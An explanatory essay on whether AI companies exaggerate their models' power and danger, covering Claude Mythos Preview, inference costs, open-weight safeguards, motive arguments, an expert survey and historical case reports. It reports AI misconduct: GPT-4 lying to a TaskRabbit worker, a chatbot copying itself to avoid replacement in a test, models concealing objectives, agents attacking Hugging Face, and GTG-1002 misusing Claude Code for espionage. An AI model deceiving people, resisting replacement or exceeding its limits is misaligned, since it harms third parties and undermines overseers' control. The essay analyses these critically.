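# Do AI companies overstate the power and danger of their models, and what changes as models get cheaper to run?

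## The claims in dispute and what it takes to run a model

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that it did not plan to release it to the general public. Some fifty selected organisations got access instead. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, responded in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, 2026) that AI companies had made fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (2026) that to a certain degree he felt "we were played".

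The dispute is older than that model. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They sell access to these models for office work, programming and research, and several of their leaders also warn publicly that the technology could cause great harm. Critics think the companies exaggerate both the power and the danger, because a product that sounds powerful attracts customers, investors and government attention. Serazio (2026) was still making this charge in October, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Others answer that the models keep improving on tests the companies do not run, and that people with nothing to sell share the worry. The cost of running a model of any given ability keeps falling, which changes who can use it and whether its developer can stop them.

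### Capability, usefulness and danger

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic considers the model too dangerous to release publicly, which is how most newspaper readers encountered the company's position. That description combines several claims. The article separates them in its next sentence, reporting that security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered but some doubted the most alarming conclusions.

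Capability is what a model can do in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, defines it as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The tester decides how many attempts the model gets, what hints come with the task and which defences it faces, and a score means little to someone who does not know these conditions.

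A model's usefulness is its value to someone doing a job, after subtracting its price, its errors and the time people spend catching them. Its danger is the harm it makes more likely or more severe, beyond what people could already do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. Bengio and colleagues call this difference marginal risk. For example, a chemistry tutor that explains only what library books already explain adds hardly any marginal risk.

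A company can describe a model's capability accurately and still overstate its usefulness. Suppose a model hunts for security flaws in programs, and one attempt in ten finds a real flaw in a test where the model has the source code and the usual protections are switched off. The claim that it can find security flaws is then true. But a software firm that buys the model gets nine false alarms for every real flaw. If an engineer needs half a day to dismiss each one, the firm spends four and a half working days on false alarms per real flaw, and may well conclude that the salesman exaggerated how useful the model would be.

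An honest test result can exaggerate the threat if real targets run protections that the tester switched off. But a model that makes a poor product can still be dangerous. An attacker with a script that automatically checks whether a break-in has worked can let the model fail nine times, using some computing time but paying no engineer to check the results. The model that disappointed the firm suits this attacker quite well. Marcus, a sceptic in this debate, similarly argues in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (2026) that Mythos could do serious damage even if it is unreliable outside fields like programming and mathematics. Models are also commonly useful without being dangerous. One that drafts insurance letters can save an office a lot of money without making anyone more able to do harm.

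Evidence for one claim is therefore often weak evidence for another. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": results in tests before release do not reliably predict practical value or risk. Firms may fail to profit from a model that scores well, while a criminal still could. Olson is suspicious of the industry, but she judges such claims separately within a single column. She finds Anthropic's evidence about software flaws unsettling and hard to judge from outside, and considers the forecasts of mass unemployment much harder to reconcile with the data.

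### Whether it is true and why they said it

Whether a company's statement about its own model is true and why the company made it are separate questions, and answering one leaves the other mostly open. A company may benefit from warning that its model is dangerous, but the warning can still be true, and the way to find out is to test the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic's caution may have been justified but also had elements of a publicity stunt.

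When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it may be sincere and right. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, came close to this view on the day of the announcement in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

The company may also be sincere and wrong. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) leans towards this view of the warnings about human extinction. It argues that the technology giants spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions surpass ordinary understanding, and did it so well that they now seem to believe it themselves. The newsletter Big Technology argued more mildly in September 2026 that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear what they are building. It said they are guessing when they put the chance of human extinction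 at ten per cent or more, and that the percentage sign makes the guess look like a calculation.

The company may also be insincere. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) calls the framing of AI as a source of both immense wealth and existential threat a "cynical misdirection" from the question of who owns and profits from the technology. Most people mean this kind of insincerity when they call a warning marketing. But an insincere warning can still be true, by luck or because the truth happens to be good for business. Proof of insincerity would remove the company's word as a reason to believe the warning, but it would not make the model any less dangerous.

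It is also not obvious whose views a company's statement represents, since a researcher may be very worried by a test result that a colleague in communications is turning into a video. Marcus quotes a friend who thinks outsiders cannot separate real concern from fear used as advertising. The friend is probably right about motives but seems too pessimistic about finding out whether the claims are true, because outsiders with access to a model can test it without knowing what anyone at the company believes.

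Companies can also understate danger, though nearly all of this argument concerns exaggeration. They have a motive to do so, because a frank warning can delay a launch or bring in a regulator. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves and that competition can lead them to put speed ahead of caution. A developer can usually understate danger without lying, by testing lightly, testing the model without the tools a determined user would give it, or publishing nothing. The same company might oversell a model's usefulness in its advertising and play down its danger in its technical documents, which is one more reason to assess each claim separately.

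### Training and inference

Much of the dispute depends on how much it costs to use a model and who runs the computers, so readers need to know a little about how models are run.

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple computing units. To find these numbers, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues report that the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a later, shorter phase, the developer trains the model on selected examples and rewards good answers, which gives the model its conversational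 manner and its tendency to refuse certain requests. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

Inference means using that file to produce output. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and runs them through the network to get a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Long answers therefore cost more than short ones. Answers from reasoning models also cost more, because these models generate pages of intermediate steps before the reply.

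The hardware a model needs depends largely on its number of active parameters and its total number of weights. Active parameters are the weights the network uses for a given token, and they determine the computation for that token, at roughly two arithmetic operations each. The total number of weights determines the memory, since the next token may use any of them. A model can therefore need relatively little computation per token and still be too large for an ordinary laptop. For example, a model with 400 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active, needs about 40 billion operations per token, the same as a 20-billion-weight model that uses all its weights. But at one byte per weight, it needs 400 gigabytes of fast memory, which no ordinary laptop has.

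Developers usually charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Anthropic set these rates at 25 and 125 dollars for Mythos Preview. A 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens, so putting one through the model would cost 3 dollars, and a 1,500-word summary would add 25 cents. A model that works through a large program for hours receives the same files and its own earlier results again and again. If that came to ten million tokens in and one million out, the bill would be 375 dollars.

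Work of that length requires a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools such as a web browser, selects its input and checks its output. A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold turns a line of that text into a command, runs it and feeds the result back to the model. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model's weights.

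Outsiders at first learn most of what they know about a new closed model from its system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. The card that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview covers topics including cybersecurity skills, the model's tendency to act against its users' or developer's intentions, and users' experiences. In it, Anthropic says it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. A system card can contain a lot of careful work, but it is written by the company that sells the model.

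### Who pays and who is in control

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. The weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, which receive the user's request and send back the answer. The developer pays for inference and either recovers the cost through subscriptions or per-token charges or absorbs it, as Anthropic did when it promised up to $100 million of free use to the organisations working with Mythos Preview.

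This arrangement gives the developer several places to put safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Refusal training is built into the weights. The other safeguards operate outside the weights, on the developer's side of the connection. They include filters that block dangerous requests or answers, staff and software that watch for suspicious patterns, and the power to close an account. The developer can also fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. Because safeguards are separate from ability, a company can sell two versions of a model with the same ability but different safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes how Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards added.

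An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, although most developers withhold the training data and code. The developer has already paid for the training, and whoever runs the model pays for the inference, either by buying hardware and electricity or by renting from a cloud company. Of the listed safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the download. The filters, monitoring and accounts stay on a server that the user never contacts. A user can also erode the refusal training by training the model a little further on examples of compliance.

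*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the company cannot see who uses the model or trace misuse to a source. Websites that host the file can remove it, which hinders casual users, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. Openness also lets hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and lets researchers check a developer's claims. The framework devotes a chapter to these benefits, and one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, releases open models.

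If a danger is real, the cost of running the model determines how many people can cause it. Suppose a model could take an untrained person through an attack on a city's water supply. If the attempt took ten million dollars of inference, few attackers could afford it, and most of those would already have other means. At a thousand dollars, almost anyone with a grudge could try, and if the weights were public, no company could refuse them access. Tse and colleagues also argue that low running costs make misuse easier, but that the largest open-weight models still require enough computing power and expertise to confine the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. At a thousand dollars, the water company's engineers could also afford to use the model to look for weak points before an attacker did.

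## Arguments from motive: who gains from warnings about AI

Most people who hear an AI company's warning cannot test the model themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the company. Some critics say companies give warnings to attract customers, while others say they want to distract the press, get convenient regulation or raise their share price. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called all of these stories clearly false. He argued that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be incredibly dumb. His arguments work better against some of the stories than others.

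### Danger as proof of power

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and repeats them as warnings. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control its users' minds accepts the app's advertising and objects to what it promises. Vinsel was describing outside commentators. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar complaint about the AI industry, arguing that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both take its immense power for granted. AI companies most need their customers to share this belief.

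Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI help sell it, because a customer who hears that AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can handle some work emails. He does not accuse anyone of lying. He thinks the warnings help sales whether "intentional or not", so proof that an executive is sincere would not refute him. But his claim is about how buyers react, and supporting it would require evidence that warnings increase sales. His own study of more than seventy AI commercials, which found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, is slight evidence against it. If the companies thought fear sold subscriptions, they would probably use some of it in their advertisements, though they may save it for investors and governments.

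Competitors make the accusation too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, so he gains if they think Anthropic's warnings are a trick. By September 2026 he agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

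Big Technology replies that the warnings are terrible marketing. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and a pause would cost far more than a frightening reputation could bring in. This is a good argument against the claim that companies deliberately talk about extinction to raise revenue. It is less convincing about individuals, because the speaker gets the attention immediately and any later regulation affects the whole company. The newsletter itself says that former employees who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this does not invalidate what they say.

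### Distraction and regulatory capture

The distraction argument holds that talk of a future apocalypse draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Bender and the philosopher Shannon Vallor made this argument to BBC Future in April 2026. Alexander summarises it as a competition for newspaper space, in which coverage of extinction takes room from coverage of plagiarism or water use.

If the argument held for individuals, people who worry about extinction would care less about ordinary harms. A survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, gives little sign of this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46 per cent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly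 set goals. But the survey has little bearing on the critics' argument, which is mainly about parliamentary committees and newspapers. A committee has limited time to divide between subjects, whereas someone answering a survey can express concern about every risk listed.

Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Alexander calls this the most popular of the stories, and it is also the most specific. If a law required every developer to spend ten million dollars a year on safety tests, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with twenty employees might have to close. A law that made developers monitor how people use their models would be even harder on open-weight developers, who cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it. A company that sells closed models could benefit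 greatly from either law, and fear of AI would help to pass it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founds and funds AI companies, said in 2023 that large technology firms were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear for regulatory capture. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, made a similar accusation that year while working for Meta, which released open-weight models. Alexander notes that LeCun, who says he is not worried, now runs an AI company worth three billion dollars. All three had reasons to want light regulation, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount their reassurances too.

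Alexander's best evidence on capture is historical. Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that competing developers would neglect safety and said he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win, which suggests that Brockman did not see the coalition as a way to make money.

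This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears for commercial reasons, but it does not show that his company's proposals are free of self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in the 1980s that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws brought them business. A company or a person can have both motives, and a person who does may find it easy to believe that the safest rules are the ones his company already meets. Amodei's beliefs in 2013 also cannot have come from tests of models built in 2026, so they are not evidence of whether those models are dangerous.

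Regulatory capture is a charge against a proposed rule, and readers can check it by reading the proposal to see who would bear the costs. A law that responds to a real danger can still mostly protect the largest companies.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had shares that the public could buy when the warnings grew loudest in September 2026, which complicates the claim that the warnings were meant to raise share prices. Both were preparing to sell shares, however, and Serazio argues that this is exactly when a company needs its technology to sound as powerful as possible. Big Technology says the warnings could have damaged both offerings.

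On 26 October Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator, so outsiders can compare what the company tells the public with what it tells investors. The document is preliminary, and Anthropic can still change it. Once a registration statement takes effect, the company is liable to investors under American law for false statements in it and for omissions that make it misleading.

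Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also discloses that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that a misbehaving model could undermine that work. The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It also warns that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company says it makes judgement calls about which models are safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that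 it will recognise every capability it ought to restrict.

Legal liability makes these statements less informative than they look. Investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company failed to mention, but nobody is likely to sue over a listed disaster that never happened. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The sentence about existential risk shows that Anthropic thought it unwise to leave the subject out, but it is poor evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

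The tone of the filing is more useful for judging the share-price story. Nolan thinks it may contain the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains instead that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Both readings seem fair, since disclosures that are bizarre for a prospectus can still be mild for Anthropic. But if the company's executives thought investors would pay extra for a technology that might kill everyone, they would hardly have discussed that danger so briefly in the document that sells the shares.

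Anthropic is certainly promoting the power of its AI to investors, though. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. So it asks investors to pay for the same development that it lists among the risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little in the filing about risks to everyone else. That is largely to be expected of a prospectus, which the law requires in order to protect people who buy shares.

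### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's claim that outside experts are just as worried rests mainly on the AI Impacts survey. For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About ten per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

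In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The question covers more than extinction, although newspapers tend to shorten the result to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Someone who expects humanity to survive but permanently lose control of its future would also give a high answer.

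The median had doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from about 16 to 18 per cent. The median exaggerates the shift in opinion because people favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a few changed minds can move it from one to the other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in the 2023 round, depending on the wording of the question, already gave at least 10 per cent.

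There is no consensus either. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and another quarter were 25 per cent or higher, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. A smaller newspaper survey of fifty Nordic researchers and experts, described in Omni's Swedish news summary *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, found a similar spread. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

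The obvious objection is the low response rate. The roughly 760 people who gave at least 10 per cent are under 4 per cent of those invited, and the survey cannot directly show what the majority who did not reply think. Worried people may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can produce large differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their average answer beforehand was 50.5 per cent.

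AI Impacts took precautions against this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the very similar 2023 survey, its lead researcher Katja Grace explains that the invitation did not mention risk, that the group paid people to take part and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. She concedes that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to answer. But she found that among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, the median was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents, so activists flooding the survey could not have produced that result.

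The check supports the sample but weakens its authority. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same number as people who have studied it, many of them may be repeating a figure they have heard, possibly from the companies, as the criti-hype argument would predict. The answers on timing also look unreliable. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Grace herself describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

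That is nearly enough to answer the argument about motive. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. This would be a defect in a survey of the whole field, but it helps in judging motive, since most respondents own no shares in Anthropic. They are not entirely disinterested, because people who have spent a career on AI may like to think it matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the related possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

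Alexander also lists prominent individuals. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both turned to warning the public in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until that year and, by Alexander's own account, left so that he could give his warnings. Hinton still fits the argument because he gave up the affiliation. Daniel Kokotajlo also gave his up when he left OpenAI in 2024, and he risked about two million dollars in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

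Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI downplay the potential power of what they are building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The marketing theory does not predict this accusation. In the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also says that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Outsiders cannot check those conversations. People who join such companies also tend to believe in powerful AI already, so former employees are not a random sample of experts. In a series of interviews that SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

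### Pauses, a shelved release and a withdrawn pledge

An expensive action is better evidence of what a company believes than a warning is, provided the company probably would not have taken it for another reason.

OpenAI took several expensive steps in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused the reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks and came after OpenAI's own AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September, the Associated Press reported another pause in training its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay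 within the limits it was given in internal tests. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are hard to explain as publicity, because a company that only wanted to look powerful could have announced its concern and carried on training. But ordinary business concerns could explain them without any fear of human extinction. A company whose agents have broken into another firm has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and the next break-in. A model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. A customer who asks it to tidy one database will want a refund if it starts on three others. The pauses are good evidence that the companies had trouble controlling their models and took the problem seriously enough to lose some weeks of work, but weak evidence for anything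 more dramatic.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge would have obliged the company to stop if a frank risk assessment found a danger it could not contain. Anthropic can now report the same danger and continue, so its warnings are somewhat weaker evidence of what it believes.

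Anthropic may never have taken the danger seriously, or it may believe its warnings but think that stopping alone would achieve nothing because a less careful competitor would take the lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who puts the chance of extinction at about half, does not accept this excuse. According to SMARTmania, he thinks the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could simply stop.

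His objection seems strong ethically, but it is less decisive as evidence about sincerity, because people regularly keep doing things they believe to be dangerous when stopping would mean losing their position. Still, when a company says its industry might end the world, pausing for a few weeks after a security failure does little to show that it believes this.

### How far to discount a warning

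A company's motive for issuing a warning affects how much evidence the warning provides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 0.9 probability of announcing that its model is dangerous if the danger is real and, because the announcement is good for business, a 0.6 probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the announcement should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by 1.5.

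A listener who starts with a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4, would have odds of only 1.5 to 4 after the announcement, or about 27 per cent. If the company had no commercial motive and would make a false announcement only one time in ten, the likelihood ratio would be 9 instead of 1.5, and the same announcement would raise the probability to 69 per cent.

If the most cynical critic is right and the company would announce danger with probability 0.9 whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should stay at 20 per cent. The announcement is then no evidence for or against danger. It would be evidence against danger only if the company were more likely to announce danger when there is none than when there is some. This could be true of a company that boasts about imaginary dangers and hides real ones, but a critic would need evidence of this beyond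 the fact that fear is profitable.

A company's silence is also evidence. In the original example, the company stays quiet with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. Its silence therefore divides the odds of danger by four, which lowers the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Silence from a company that readily announces dangers is thus quite informative, unless the company has equally strong motives for understating them.

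Several warnings can't be treated as independent evidence either. If two companies each gave a warning with a ratio of 1.5, and each had judged the matter separately, the combined ratio would be 2.25. But their employees read the same papers and move between the same firms, and each company has a commercial reason to match the other's announcements, so the second warning adds less than the first. The same applies to the warning from the 1,580 researchers, whose motives are less suspect but most of whom had not seen the companies' unreleased models.

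The critics' arguments therefore justify giving much less weight to what companies say about their own models, particularly when the claim is vague and the company loses nothing by making it. But they don't justify putting the probability of danger near zero.

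## Case reports: company warnings and incidents checked against the record

Readers who give little weight to a company's word can still check how its earlier statements turned out. Several of those statements have become famous since 2019, and outsiders now know enough about most of them to say which parts were accurate.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion weights. The company feared that people would misuse the larger versions, and VentureBeat reported that the company was thinking of automatically produced deepfakes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the plan as a staged release, in which OpenAI would publish larger and larger versions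 and study the risks between releases. The second version came out in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

Outsiders could test the fear by building such a model themselves, which took them a few months, and by watching for misuse. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also noted that the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was still holding back. Nobody had yet published a model of the full size, and some other developers had also adopted staged release. The count of replications comes from OpenAI, but the company had no reason to inflate it, because holding back a model does little good if five other groups have one and any of them can publish it.

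When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the largest and most worrying version had not been public during those nine months, and the next largest had been public for only about three. The low level of misuse could mean that the models were harmless or that the staged release worked. Tests by OpenAI's partners are more informative. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so by November withholding the largest was preventing very little. But an earlier Cornell study found that 72 per cent of one group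 judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although some of the GPT-2 samples were hand-picked. A centre at the Middlebury Institute also showed that the model could write propaganda for four extremist ideologies after some extra training. The misuse that OpenAI feared was therefore possible, though apparently very few people attempted it.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare". In the same article, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach as a precedent. He said AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle dangerous work, and would have to create some if none existed.

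Clark's defence is reasonable, but if a company will hold back a fairly harmless model for practice, its decision to hold one back is weak evidence of danger. The GPT-2 warning looks like a false alarm, though the precaution only delayed a free research model by nine months, and OpenAI published the evidence that its fear had not come true. The case doesn't justify dismissing every later warning, as some people do, because a mistake about a model from 2019 doesn't show whether a model from 2026 is dangerous.

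### The TaskRabbit worker and the chatbot that copied itself

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported that the model got a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle itself, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on American television and in the New York Times as evidence that AI could already manipulate people.

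Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compared the story with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with the website on its behalf. When the model lost track of the task halfway through, they supplied reasoning to remind it that it could not solve captchas but the worker could. According to Quanta, the system card mentions none of these prompts or interventions.

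On 14 April 2026, Quanta also corrected its own account, which had misdescribed how people guided the model. The corrected essay still credits the instructions to OpenAI's researchers, just after saying that the Alignment Research Center ran the experiment.

In the corrected version, GPT-4 made up the lie while following a plan that people had given it. Quanta plays down the lie because chatbots produce statistically likely text, and the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor eyesight. That may well be how GPT-4 arrived at the lie, but the worker still believed it. The test is decent evidence that the model could deceive someone during a task, but very poor evidence that it would think of hiring and deceiving someone by itself, which is the part that made television audiences gasp. The system card left out the details that readers needed to distinguish the two.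 Quanta explains the omission by saying that frightening stories are excellent advertising. That is a guess about motive, but the omission did make GPT-4 look more independent than the test had shown.

Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. He said researchers had told a chatbot that they were going to replace it, then discovered that it had copied itself onto another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo's researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, told it that nothing else mattered and asked it to repeat the goal at every step. They then showed it a company email saying that its replacement would not pursue that goal. The material they gave it also explained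 how it could copy itself.

Hinton told Quanta that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The essay does not establish that this paragraph and the Apollo transcripts describe the same test. Hinton said he believed the story because any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that this is an old and wrong assumption about intelligence. A person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee, she said, does not start gathering resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

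The transcripts fit Hinton's argument better than Quanta admits. In the instructions that Quanta quotes, nobody told the chatbot to value its survival. The testers gave it a different goal, and it preserved itself to pursue that goal, as Hinton says an agent would. But they also told it to disregard everything else and pointed out the escape route, so the test cannot show what a model would do under ordinary instructions, and it certainly cannot show that the model has a will to live. Mitchell warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

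### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Both of those stories came from tests, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a real attack. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, tricked Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code into helping the group spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic claimed the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. In a shorter public summary, the company said people had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, and called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

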